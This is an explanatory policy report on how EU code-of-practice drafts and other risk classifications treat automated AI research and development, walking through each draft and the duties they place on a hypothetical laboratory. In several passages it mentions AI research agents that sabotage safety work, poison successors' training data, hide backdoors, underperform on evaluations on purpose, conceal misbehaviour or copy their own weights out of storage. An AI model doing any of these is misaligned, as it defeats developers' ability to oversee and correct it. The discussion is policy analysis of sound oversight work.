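# How government and scientific risk classifications treat automated AI research and development

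## What research automation is and where a risk classification can put it

Research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. The leading AI companies already use their current models to help build new ones, and the models' share of the work grew quickly in 2026. Governments and scientific bodies disagree about where research automation belongs in their classifications of the risks from advanced AI. Some classifications give it its own entry, some include it under the danger that people lose control of AI systems, and others omit it. Duties often attach to the entries, so a company may have to measure and report its research automation under one text but have no duties for the same work under another.

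### The steps of AI research

AI systems take over some steps of AI research sooner than others. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, orders the steps roughly from the easiest to automate to the hardest. Engineering comes first: writing and debugging code, making it run faster, and managing clusters of computers. Running experiments is next, including gathering and analysing the data. The third step is ideation, which means proposing experiments and interpreting the results. Strategy and leadership come last, and involve setting a direction, choosing between projects, and coordinating the people and machines that work on them. One company employee at the workshop described using AI tools for work that falls near the easy end of this order, generating about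 a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August, by the company's own measure, and did not work fully autonomously in any measured area.

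The order of automation follows the ladder only loosely. OpenAI put its agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users, though both are engineers' work. Ideas still come mostly from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) recounts that, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, researchers on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they named as central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described ideas that had taken shape in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers' accounts of who thought of what are weak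 evidence, but they suggest that AI has begun to contribute to ideation.

Definitions of research automation differ on whether it must speed up progress. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, and treats whether progress speeds up as a separate question. The second definition is more useful here because some classifications depend on the automation itself and others on the speed of progress.

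### Recursive self-improvement

Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. The word "self" is a little misleading, because in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) it means only that the process refers back to itself, and no system has to rewrite its own code. It is enough for a model to help engineers design its successor, provided that the successor helps more with the next one.

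People also use "recursive self-improvement" in a much narrower sense. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses it only for an AI system that designs and develops its successor without human intervention, whereas OpenAI applies it to the whole process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. This difference explains some otherwise confusing disagreements. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could write in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" while his company reported no fully autonomous research. What follows uses the broad sense, in which people may still be part of the loop.

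*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the claim that AI assists research from the stronger claims that improvements in AI reinforce this assistance and that the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. Evidence for the first claim does not prove the other two. The main obstacle to the stronger claims is the work that AI does not yet speed up. By Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of a project's time goes into a task that AI makes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If coding takes half the time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project runs about 1.8 times as fast, and faster coding alone can never make it more than twice as fast.

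Those who expect an explosive acceleration reply that the remaining half will eventually be automated too, because faster progress will sooner produce systems that can do it. Toner and colleagues found that evidence is unlikely to settle the dispute in advance. Sceptics can take each newly automated task as one of the easy ones that come before progress stalls, while optimists can expect the next model to remove any bottleneck that appears. Anyone who drafts a risk classification has to do so without knowing which side is right.

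### What a risk classification does

A risk classification, or taxonomy, sorts risks into categories. A law, a code of practice or a company's safety framework (a published document that sets out the risks the company tracks, its thresholds and its safeguards) can attach duties to those categories. The developer then has to look for each listed risk, measure it, report the results, and act to reduce the risk if the measurement passes a threshold.

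Outsiders learn about anything the list omits only if a developer volunteers it. Toner and colleagues judged in January 2026 that public knowledge of research automation depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, and that the first transparency laws did not focus on it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by arguing that the details risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. That argument is reasonable,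 but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check METR's conclusions.

Lists of AI risks tend to mix four kinds of thing, which a house fire can illustrate. The *harm* is the deaths and the ruined house. The *hazard* is the dangerous situation that produces the harm, in this case a fire burning out of control. A *source* gives the fire somewhere to start, like petrol in the garage, which can sit there for years without hurting anyone. An *accelerating condition*, such as a dry wind, doesn't start a fire but makes any fire spread faster, whatever its source, and leaves the fire brigade less time to respond.

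In AI, deaths and damage are again the harm. Loss of control, in which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system, is a hazard. A model's skill at breaking into computer networks is a source. Fast progress in capabilities is an accelerating condition, because it brings every other danger sooner and leaves people less time to prepare.

Research automation can fit several categories in a risk classification, though it is never itself the harm. It is a source of risk when treated as a skill that a model has, and an amplifier of other risks when treated as a cause of faster progress. It can also contribute to the hazard directly. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes two dangers. The first is that as agents do more of the research, people understand and check less of it, so an agent with unintended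 goals or a rogue employee could sabotage safety work without anyone noticing. The second is that faster research could produce dangerous capabilities before governments or safety teams are ready. Either can occur without the other, since a company could hand most of its research to agents and see little acceleration, or speed up a great deal while its staff still check everything.

Neither route requires full automation. METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report from February for overlooking the possibility that AI research speeds up substantially long before machines do all of it. But Chan and colleagues point out that automation could also improve oversight, since it frees researchers' time for checking and agents leave fuller records of their work than people do. They also stress the order in which capabilities arrive, because the acceleration could be a net benefit if it brings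 defensive tools forward faster than offensive ones.

### Five places for research automation

Drafters who worry mainly about speed will tend to file research automation differently from drafters who worry mainly about oversight. They have five options.

A risk classification can make research automation a category of its own. Developers must then assess it directly, including how much of the work AI does and how fast capabilities are growing, even when there is no sign of any other listed danger. The argument for a separate category is that automation affects many dangers at once, and no other category covers them all. The argument against it is that drafters must define where ordinary tool use ends and a risk begins, and some observers consider AI in the laboratory no more remarkable than spreadsheets replacing paper.

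Risk classifications can treat research automation as part of loss of control. The developer then examines it as one way people might lose the ability to direct or stop their systems. This suits the concern about oversight but fits the concern about speed less well, because a laboratory whose models follow instructions exactly can still reach a dangerous weapons capability years before anyone has prepared for it.

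Research automation can also appear as a risk source or a capability of concern. The developer then considers it when assessing some other risk to which it could contribute. Google DeepMind's safety framework, in the version that Clymer and colleagues quote, comes close to this approach. The risk it describes is the misuse of models that can accelerate AI progress, which could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

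A red line forbids something outright, whereas the other placements call for measurement and management. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a red line under which an AI system may work on improving itself or another AI system only with people's explicit approval and help. Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. An engineer who clicks "accept" on a thousand changes a day would meet some interpretations of the term but not others.

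Finally, a classification can leave out research automation. The developer then doesn't have to assess automation itself, though the text may still apply once automation has contributed to a harm or hazard that is listed.

"Systemic risk" has different meanings in EU law and in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence by an international group of experts. In EU law, it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models, and loss of control is one such risk. The International AI Safety Report uses the term for broad social effects of AI, such as those on labour markets and human autonomy, and covers loss of control under a different heading.

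### The example laboratory

A single hypothetical developer, the example laboratory, makes it possible to compare what the classifications require. It meets six conditions:

- Its annual revenue is above $500 million.
- It has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations that make up training.
- It uses that model only inside the company.
- AI leads a quarter of its research work.
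- Its capability progress has doubled in speed.
- It has observed no misaligned behaviour, meaning no sign of a model pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

The laboratory's revenue and computing use make it a large developer under US state laws on frontier AI. Whether rules cover its internal use of AI is a separate question, because many were written with product launches in mind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that requirements triggered by public deployment do not address the risks of automated research. This case is realistic, since The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased.

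"Leads" is level 4 on a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI rates each research task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. So a human in the example laboratory still approves everything that AI leads. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are quite subjective, and another assessor might put the same laboratory's share well above or below a quarter.

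The doubling of speed is a separate condition because faster labour does not necessarily produce equally faster progress. If a company's AI is worth as much as having its staff run five times faster, to use the terms of *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, its models will not necessarily improve five times faster, since labour is only one input. The gap at Anthropic appears to be wide. Users of its most capable internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, while METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. Self-reported productivity is a poor measure and the two figures have different baselines, but they are far enough apart to justify treating labour and progress separately.

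The condition about misaligned behaviour separates fast research from loss of control. If the laboratory had caught a model sabotaging an experiment, any classification that covers loss of control would apply for that reason alone, and nobody could tell whether the automation and speed would have triggered a classification by themselves. Because no misaligned behaviour was found, only the automation and speed remain to be classified. The situation resembles one of three futures that Anthropic has sketched, in which efficiency keeps rising and people remain in control of the direction. The Decoder reported that Anthropic still saw dangers in that future, including authoritarian surveillance and tailored manipulation campaigns.

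Real laboratories in 2026 have less clean records than the example laboratory. OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The condition also requires only that the example laboratory has *observed* nothing. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems' attempts to hide misbehaviour could make it hard to tell whether safety is improving. The more research a laboratory automates, the fewer people are close enough to the work to notice misbehaviour. Drafters who share this concern have a reason to classify research automation under loss of control even when nothing has yet gone wrong.

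## The EU code of practice: from a separate risk to a part of loss of control

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models. A code of practice explains these duties in more detail. Companies may sign it to help demonstrate that they comply with the Act, although following the code isn't conclusive proof. Three drafts and a final text appeared between November 2024 and July 2025. The code first listed research automation as a separate systemic risk, but the final text treats it as one of several things that might cause people to lose control of a model.

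The authors were independent experts chosen by the European Commission's AI Office to lead four working groups. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that around 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. More than two-thirds of the participants were academics or individual experts, while companies that provide general-purpose models accounted for 4%. Those companies also had separate workshops with the AI Office, where Caroli expected the frankest exchanges.

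### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The drafters had to work within the Act's definition of systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), such a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' wide reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the series of businesses and users between a model's developer and the people it eventually affects.

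Research automation easily fits the part about capabilities, since only advanced models can do much of the work. The other parts are harder to apply, because any harm comes later, from the models that automated research produces or from something an agent did while nobody was checking. The value chain is also awkward to apply to the example laboratory, which uses its model only inside the company. A dangerous skill or hidden flaw could plausibly still spread when the laboratory eventually sells a successor, but the successor would then be at least as much the source of the risk as the model that helped to build it.

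Article 56 calls for a code that identifies the type and nature of systemic risks, "including their sources, where appropriate". The law therefore distinguishes a risk from its source, and the drafters had to decide whether research automation was a risk or a source of risk. Article 56 also requires them to take international approaches into account.

Recital 110 gives more guidance, although recitals only explain the reasoning behind an EU law and help people interpret it; they don't create duties. Its examples of systemic risk include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. It also lists risks that international approaches had already identified, including models copying themselves or training other models. This wording is narrower than research automation because training is only one step of AI research. A model could retrain a copy of itself without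 having any new ideas, or design experiments and leave the training to people. Still, this is the closest the recital comes to research automation, and lawmakers listed it separately from problems of control and alignment with human intent, so a separate entry for research automation in the code would have had some basis in the Act.

### Four versions of the risk list

The drafters kept one list of systemic risks that every signatory has to address and another of model capabilities that could create such risks. The place of research automation changed in both lists.

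| Version | Number of listed risks | Research automation in the list of risks | Research automation in the list of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | 6 | A risk of its own | Absent, apart from an "ability to train other models" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | 5 | An example of loss of human oversight | Present |
| Third draft, March 2025 | 4 | Part of loss of control | Present |
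| Final text, July 2025 | 4 | A possible cause of loss of control | Present |

Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Matthias Samwald and colleagues released the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 14 November 2024. Measure 6.1 committed signatories to treating six things as systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, large-scale discrimination and "Automated use of models for AI Research and Development". The drafters reasoned that research automation "could greatly increase the pace of AI development" and so lead to unpredictable developments of models with systemic risk.

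The drafters were worried about speed. Loss of control was listed separately and covered the inability to control powerful autonomous models, so the example laboratory would have had to assess its research automation despite its clean record. The drafters also included feedback loops, a fair description of recursive self-improvement, among the ways a risk could develop. From the second draft onwards, they wrote of "compounding or cascading" effects instead.

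A weakness of the entry was that it didn't describe how people might be harmed. It warned only that research automation could lead to more models with systemic risk, and readers had to look in the other five entries for the harms those models might cause.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the same team, followed on 19 December, according to the European Commission. Its list of risks, now in Measure 3.2, kept five of the original six and dropped the separate entry for research automation. The drafters renamed loss of control "loss of human oversight" and gave "automated AI research and development" as an example of it, alongside models that evade oversight or tend to deceive. They also added research automation to the capabilities that signatories would consider when analysing any systemic risk.

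The drafters kept the argument about speed almost word for word. They still described capabilities that could "greatly accelerate" AI research and bring unpredictable developments, but now under a heading about oversight. The argument fits there if one imagines a company whose staff can no longer follow what their own research programme is doing. "Oversight" was arguably the better word for that situation, because people can lose track of thousands of automated experiments while keeping full power to shut the machines down. The entry also covered failures of oversight that could lead to other systemic risks, which left room for the idea that research automation makes many dangers worse.

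The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues published in March 2025, restored the heading "loss of control", which the drafters said stakeholders had found clearer. The wording on research automation changed more. The entry now covered capabilities for "autonomous AI research and development" that could lead to the "unpredictable emergence" of models with systemic risk "without adequate risk mitigations".

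The third draft no longer mentioned acceleration, but it kept part of the concern behind it, that dangerous models might arrive before anyone had built safeguards for them. It also replaced "automated" with "autonomous", which is narrower because much automated research still has a person in charge. The glossary defined "including" as introducing the minimum that a term covers, and the entry on loss of control "further includes" research capabilities, so signatories could hardly have assessed loss of control while ignoring them.

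The third draft also gave an example of what an unacceptable level of loss of control might look like, in which a model sabotages the development of future models by poisoning their training data and hiding backdoors in the code that runs them. The drafters cautioned that the example illustrated a format and that they weren't endorsing its content. It still shows how research automation looks when it is classified under loss of control. The danger, regardless of how fast the research goes, is an AI research assistant that secretly works against its developers, much like the one Clymer and colleagues feared.

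The final text is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues completed in July 2025. Its Appendix 1.4 lists four "specified systemic risks": weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The appendix now properly defines loss of control in terms of people's ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists what it "may emerge from", including misalignment, deception, self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". Appendix 1.3.1 separately lists, as item 11, the capability "to automate AI research and development", which the drafters treat as a potential source of systemic risk.

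In the two middle drafts, research automation was an example of the listed risk. In the final text it is a possible cause of that risk, so a developer has to ask whether its research automation could lead to people losing control. The drafters also dropped the clause about other systemic risks, so the definition does not cover obedient models that reach a weapons capability too early.

How the code applies to the example laboratory depends partly on the word "autonomously". A person approves everything that AI leads there, so the laboratory could argue that its models don't create or improve anything autonomously. An assessor could question how meaningful that approval is, and the signatories have agreed to read the code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. This dispute doesn't arise for the entry in the list of capabilities, because a model can be capable of automating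 research however closely people supervise it.

The laboratory's doubled speed is harder to classify, because nothing in the final entry on loss of control refers to it. Elsewhere, the chapter notes that some risks have "high velocity" and can develop faster than the measures against them, and signatories recognise that they should extrapolate from research and development trajectories when they identify risks. Those passages give a careful developer reasons to consider acceleration, and the code requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. But only the first draft plainly stated that faster AI development is a risk in its own right.

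### The drafters' reasons

The first draft ended its list by asking the public what criteria should decide whether something is a systemic risk. In the second draft, five weeks later, the drafters offered an answer and explained how they had changed the list. They wrote that they had "clarified that model capabilities are not risks in themselves", although developers should consider capabilities when they analyse risks. They added that many of the listed capabilities have beneficial uses, and that a model with one of these capabilities doesn't necessarily pose a systemic risk.

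This is sensible as a general principle. A model's ability to run experiments is a source of risk, and the code needs to list such sources separately from the risks themselves. The principle also follows the Act's distinction between risks and their sources.

This explanation is less convincing as a full account of why research automation stopped being a separate risk. Cyber offence also rests on a capability, yet the second draft kept it as a listed risk and listed offensive cyber capabilities as a source of risk. The drafters did this by describing the outcome, large-scale attacks on critical systems, in the risk's entry. They could have tried the same with research automation, for instance by describing a rate of progress that leaves governments and safety teams no time to prepare.

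The original entry concerned the automated *use* of models for AI research, not a capability. Two companies might own equally capable models, but if one uses its model to run a quarter of its research and the other uses its model only to answer customers' questions, only the first is automating its research. By turning the entry into a capability, the drafters shifted attention from how a company uses its model to what the model could do.

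The second draft also set out the considerations that the drafters had used to choose the listed risks. Some came from Article 3(65), and some concerned the nature of a risk, such as how fast it materialises and whether anyone can reverse it. Three were practical:

- Coverage: major international frameworks recognise the risk sufficiently. The drafters named four examples, among them the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers and the interim version of the International AI Safety Report.
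- Assessability: the developer of a model can meaningfully assess the risk, using methods that exist or that someone could reasonably develop.
- Established practice: companies, scientists or others have already shown that they can assess some aspects of it.

The drafters didn't publish each risk's scores, so any account of how research automation scored is a guess. Assessability might have counted against it, because a developer can measure how much of its own research AI performs, but the pace of the whole field also depends on its competitors. However, the drafters had allowed for that sort of difficulty by accepting that a developer might sometimes be able to assess a risk without being able to reduce it.

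Established practice seems a less likely obstacle. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, observed that the third draft largely drew on companies' existing safety practices. Some companies had already begun to treat research automation as a danger in their own frameworks. Loss of control stayed on the list, though it was hardly easier to assess than research automation at the end of 2024. The evidence on research automation has grown a great deal since then, so it might fare differently against the three criteria today.

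The drafters removed the criteria from the third draft, saying that they might change and could depend on each signatory's circumstances. They did not restore the entry for research automation. In the final text, they describe the list as following from the types, nature and sources of risk, taking into account international approaches and recital 110.

Neither the notes to the second draft nor those to the third explain why research automation in particular lost its entry. By contrast, when large-scale discrimination left the main list in March 2025, the drafters said that they considered some of the displaced risks serious but better handled through other parts of the AI Act or other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules. The drafters reclassified research automation as a capability. It is reasonable to infer that they did so on the principle that capabilities aren't risks, since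 the principle and the change appeared in the same document.

### Responses to the consultations

Companies, civil society groups and researchers sent the drafters 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. Comments on the first draft were due by 28 November 2024, which left three weeks to read them and produce the second draft. The drafters admitted that the time had been short and that they had concentrated on clarifications and essential details.

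Much of the public argument about the risk list concerned fundamental rights. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected that the selected risks left out discrimination and privacy, which both appear in recital 110. Torchio and Goodgeri's study for the European Policy Centre, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025), follows the list through all four versions. It discusses what happened to discrimination but doesn't mention research automation, which lost its entry one draft earlier. It also welcomes the final text for no longer distinguishing between tiers of systemic risk. That is too generous, because Appendix 1.4 still singles out four risks that every signatory must identify.

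Some companies were more interested in the cost of compliance. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry-side paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to fixed shares of engineering hours for risk assessment, reports every six months and "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators. It doesn't mention research automation. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that companies lobbied to have the entry removed, because the paper concerns a draft that no longer contained the entry, and a company with strong views could have expressed them in the separate workshops. Torchio and Goodgeri cite a finding by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission, but they don't connect that access with research automation.

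One company, Hugging Face, which runs the leading platform for sharing AI models, did address the entry directly. In December 2024 it published a summary of its comments on the first draft, based on a submission that Bruna Trevelin co-wrote. The company argued in *EU AI Act* (2024) that the item on research automation "is not in itself a risk or even a hazard" and was at best a risk factor for other risks.

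The comment was part of a broader criticism of the list. Hugging Face thought that the drafters had borrowed their categories from the safety frameworks of a few large developers, and that remote dangers were taking attention from more likely ones, such as widespread failures after companies put immature AI into critical services. It also argued that speculative categories favour big companies, because small developers have no shared, tested methods for dealing with them. Hugging Face had an interest in this argument, since many of its users are small developers. But its point about evidence is valid regardless of that interest, and there was far less evidence about research automation in 2024 than there is now.

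Hugging Face summarized the entry loosely, as the "automatic use of AI in research". That could include a chemist using a chatbot, whereas the drafters had written specifically about AI research and development. The broader description makes the entry seem less reasonable than it was. But Hugging Face's objection to the classification is strong. The first draft did not identify any harm from research automation itself, and something that is dangerous only because it affects other risks does look like a risk factor.

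Someone could accept all of this and still want to keep the original entry, because a developer that examines each danger separately may never assess the combined effect of accelerating them all. Keeping the entry would make the list less tidy, since one item would be a different kind of thing from the rest.

The second draft appeared a week after Hugging Face's article, and its note that capabilities "are not risks in themselves" closely resembles the company's phrase. The drafters may have taken the point from Hugging Face's submission, from someone else's, or from their own discussions. They kept loss of control as a category, although the company had dismissed it as a speculative notion without a clear definition, and moved research automation into it. Hugging Face had called research automation a factor in "other risks", but the final list of specified risks explicitly connects it only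 to loss of control.

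## What the EU classification requires of a developer

A company that signs the code's safety chapter commits to a long procedure for each systemic risk it identifies. It must apply the whole procedure to the four specified risks, which include loss of control, regardless of its own view of them. The code sets out no separate procedure for sources of risk, such as the capability to automate AI research.

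### The duties attached to a specified risk

In Measure 2.1, Samwald and colleagues require a company to look for risks that its model might pose and analyse which of them are systemic. The company must then add the four specified risks, whether or not it has evidence for them. The example laboratory must therefore assess loss of control, even though it has never seen its model misbehave.

Measure 2.2 calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios describing how each risk might turn into harm, and the developer chooses which ones to write. That choice affects the later analysis, which builds on the scenarios. If the developer writes only about a model that resists being switched off, its evaluators may never examine the model's research work. A scenario in which an agent tampers with the training of its successor would give them a reason to look for sabotage.

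Commitment 3 covers the analysis. The company gathers background information, such as forecasts of computing use, and tests the model. It then works out how the harm could occur, estimates its probability and severity, and keeps monitoring the model after release. The estimates can be numbers or labels such as "moderate" or "critical".

Appendix 3 requires evaluators to try to draw out everything the model can do and to guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. They must also test the model with the tools it will have in use, which for the laboratory's model would include whatever its research agents use to write code and launch experiments. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Qualified outsiders must also run tests, unless the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that meets the code's criteria, or the company has searched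 for qualified evaluators and found none.

### Tiers, forecasts and the decision to proceed

The company must next decide whether each risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1 it defines tiers, which are levels of risk based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For risks other than the four specified ones, the company may use other criteria where tiers aren't suitable. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a plain-language guide from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the mistaken impression that every risk needs tiers.

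Companies set their own tiers. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in consultations on the chapter, argues in *GPAI Code of Practice* that commercial actors should not decide which dangers to society are acceptable. This is a fair worry, since a company that wants to release a model has an obvious reason to set the next tier just above it. ALLAI also claims that no systemic risk is ever acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, because the Act allows companies to sell models with systemic risk as long as they assess and reduce it.

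Measure 1.1 requires the company to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and to explain its assumptions. Suppose that before its progress doubled in speed, the laboratory expected to reach its next tier for cyber offence in twelve months. If the doubled pace holds, it will take six. A laboratory that kept the twelve-month forecast while its own records showed the doubling would have trouble justifying its assumptions.

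The safety margin in Measure 4.1 works similarly. When a company judges a risk acceptable, it must leave room for error, including for improvements in capability after the assessment. If testing takes a month and the laboratory now makes as much progress in that month as it used to make in two, the old margin is too small. A careful signatory therefore has to account for acceleration in both calculations.

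The assessment affects research inside the company as well as sales. Under Measure 4.2, signatories proceed with the "development", sale or "use" of a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable against their own criteria. If the laboratory found the risk of loss of control unacceptable, it would have to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before its agents carried on with their research.

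Some of the required safeguards suit an automated laboratory well. Samwald and colleagues define insider threats to include AI models as well as disgruntled employees, so Appendix 4.4 commits signatories to run models in isolated environments and check training data for tampering, to guard against sabotage by the models. These duties would be the same whether research automation were classified as a risk or as a source of risk.

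The company then explains its decision in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one. The report includes the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and the results of the evaluations, with random samples of the model's outputs.

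Two of the code's instructions for the report directly concern research automation. Measure 7.1 calls for a description of how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee and evaluate models. Measure 7.3 calls for a high-level account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. Signatories must update the report if the model's use changes enough to undermine their case that the risks are acceptable.

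Finally, signatories report serious incidents. The deadlines run from the moment the company learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations

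Faster research isn't an incident of any kind. If an agent sabotaged an experiment and staff caught it in time, the sabotage would probably count only as a near miss. A near miss can require a company to review its framework or update its Model Report, but it doesn't start any of these deadlines.

### What the laboratory could leave out

Signatories don't have to set tiers, forecast dates or estimate the probability of harm for a source of risk. Appendix 1.3 lists sources "for the purpose of systemic risk identification", although the safety margin must also allow for changes in these sources. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) interprets the list as slightly more demanding, arguing that signatories would have to evaluate any internal model covered by the Act for its ability to automate AI research.

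The text of the code doesn't quite support this, because the evaluations in Commitment 3 concern the risks a company has identified, not the sources of those risks. Pistillo is probably right in practice, though, because autonomous AI development is one of the listed causes of loss of control, which every signatory must assess. A company that never tested whether its model could develop AI autonomously would have a weak assessment of that risk.

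One way to isolate the list's effect is to imagine that the first draft's entry on research automation had stayed in the final text as a fifth specified risk, with nothing else changed.

| Evidence | If research automation were a fifth specified risk | Under the final text |
|---|---|---|
| The quarter of research that AI leads | Could help define a tier, alongside the model's research capabilities | A description of how the company uses the model, with no figure required |
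| The doubled speed of progress | Part of the danger itself, with an estimate of the probability and severity of harm | Relevant to forecasts and safety margins for other risks |
| Forecasts | When research automation will reach its next tier | When the four specified risks will reach theirs |
| Outside evaluation | Tests of research automation and its effects | Tests for loss of control, which may include research tasks |
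| Reasons for proceeding | Why the automation and acceleration are acceptable | Why the risk of loss of control is acceptable |

The fifth entry would require the laboratory to produce evidence about acceleration even if it had perfect control of its models. The laboratory would have to state how much progress could speed up before the risk became unacceptable, and what it would do at that point.

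Under the final text, a developer could leave out both how fast its research is moving and how much of the work AI leads. Its assessment of loss of control could show that its agents follow instructions, that engineers approve their work and that nobody has found any sabotage. This evidence would be relevant and reassuring, but the AI Office could not learn from it how fast the research was moving. The Model Report would mention that the developer uses AI in its research, but "our engineers use the model to write code and run experiments" could describe a developer where AI leads 3% of the work or one where it leads 25%.

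The AI Office might still notice faster progress if a company's forecast timelines became much shorter from one version of its framework to the next. It would have to infer the cause, because a company can shorten a forecast for many reasons, such as buying more chips. Measure 7.5 may help, because it requires the Model Report to include information about material changes to the systemic risk landscape, and a doubling of the pace of progress is arguably one. But the measure's examples are technical developments such as new architectures and training techniques, so a laboratory that had only handed more of its work to agents could argue that it had nothing to report.

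The open search for risks in Measure 2.1 is the other way the Code could cover the laboratory's acceleration. Signatories consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples such as major accidents and the concentration of power. They also consider whether a risk could outpace the measures against it, set off other risks or arise from the actions of a few companies. The acceleration plausibly has all three characteristics. If the laboratory concluded that acceleration was a systemic risk, it would have to write scenarios, run evaluations and justify its decision as it does for loss of control, though it could choose criteria other than tiers.

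The laboratory makes that judgement, however, and has much less work to do if the answer is no. It could argue that harm from acceleration would come from later models and belongs in those models' assessments. The Model Report must describe how the laboratory looked for risks, but the code doesn't clearly require the laboratory to give a reason for each risk it rejected.

The AI Office can influence the search for systemic risks without revising the code. Signatories must take into account relevant information from the Office and the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. If either published an opinion that accelerating research could be a systemic risk, a signatory could hardly leave that risk out of its initial list. The signatory would then have to analyze the risk, but could still conclude that it wasn't systemic.

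### Models that never leave the company

These duties matter only if the AI Act applies to the laboratory's model, which nobody outside the company uses. Article 55(1)(b) is broad. It requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development, placing on the market, or use" of their models, and research automation uses one model to develop another. But according to recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models apply once a company has placed the model on the market. The Act may therefore cover risks from development only for models that eventually reach customers.

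The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) narrow the gap for unreleased models. Under them, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, and the Commission expects developers to assess systemic risk throughout. Any later version that the same developer builds from that run counts as the same model. A developer therefore can't treat a research model as separate and unreleased if it is a more heavily trained version of a model it already sells. The developer has a much stronger argument that the duties don't apply if the research model comes from a new pre-training run.

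The guidelines also treat internal use as placing a model on the market when the work is "essential" to a product or service the company offers to others, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission writes that internal use qualifies "at least" in those cases, so other cases may also qualify.

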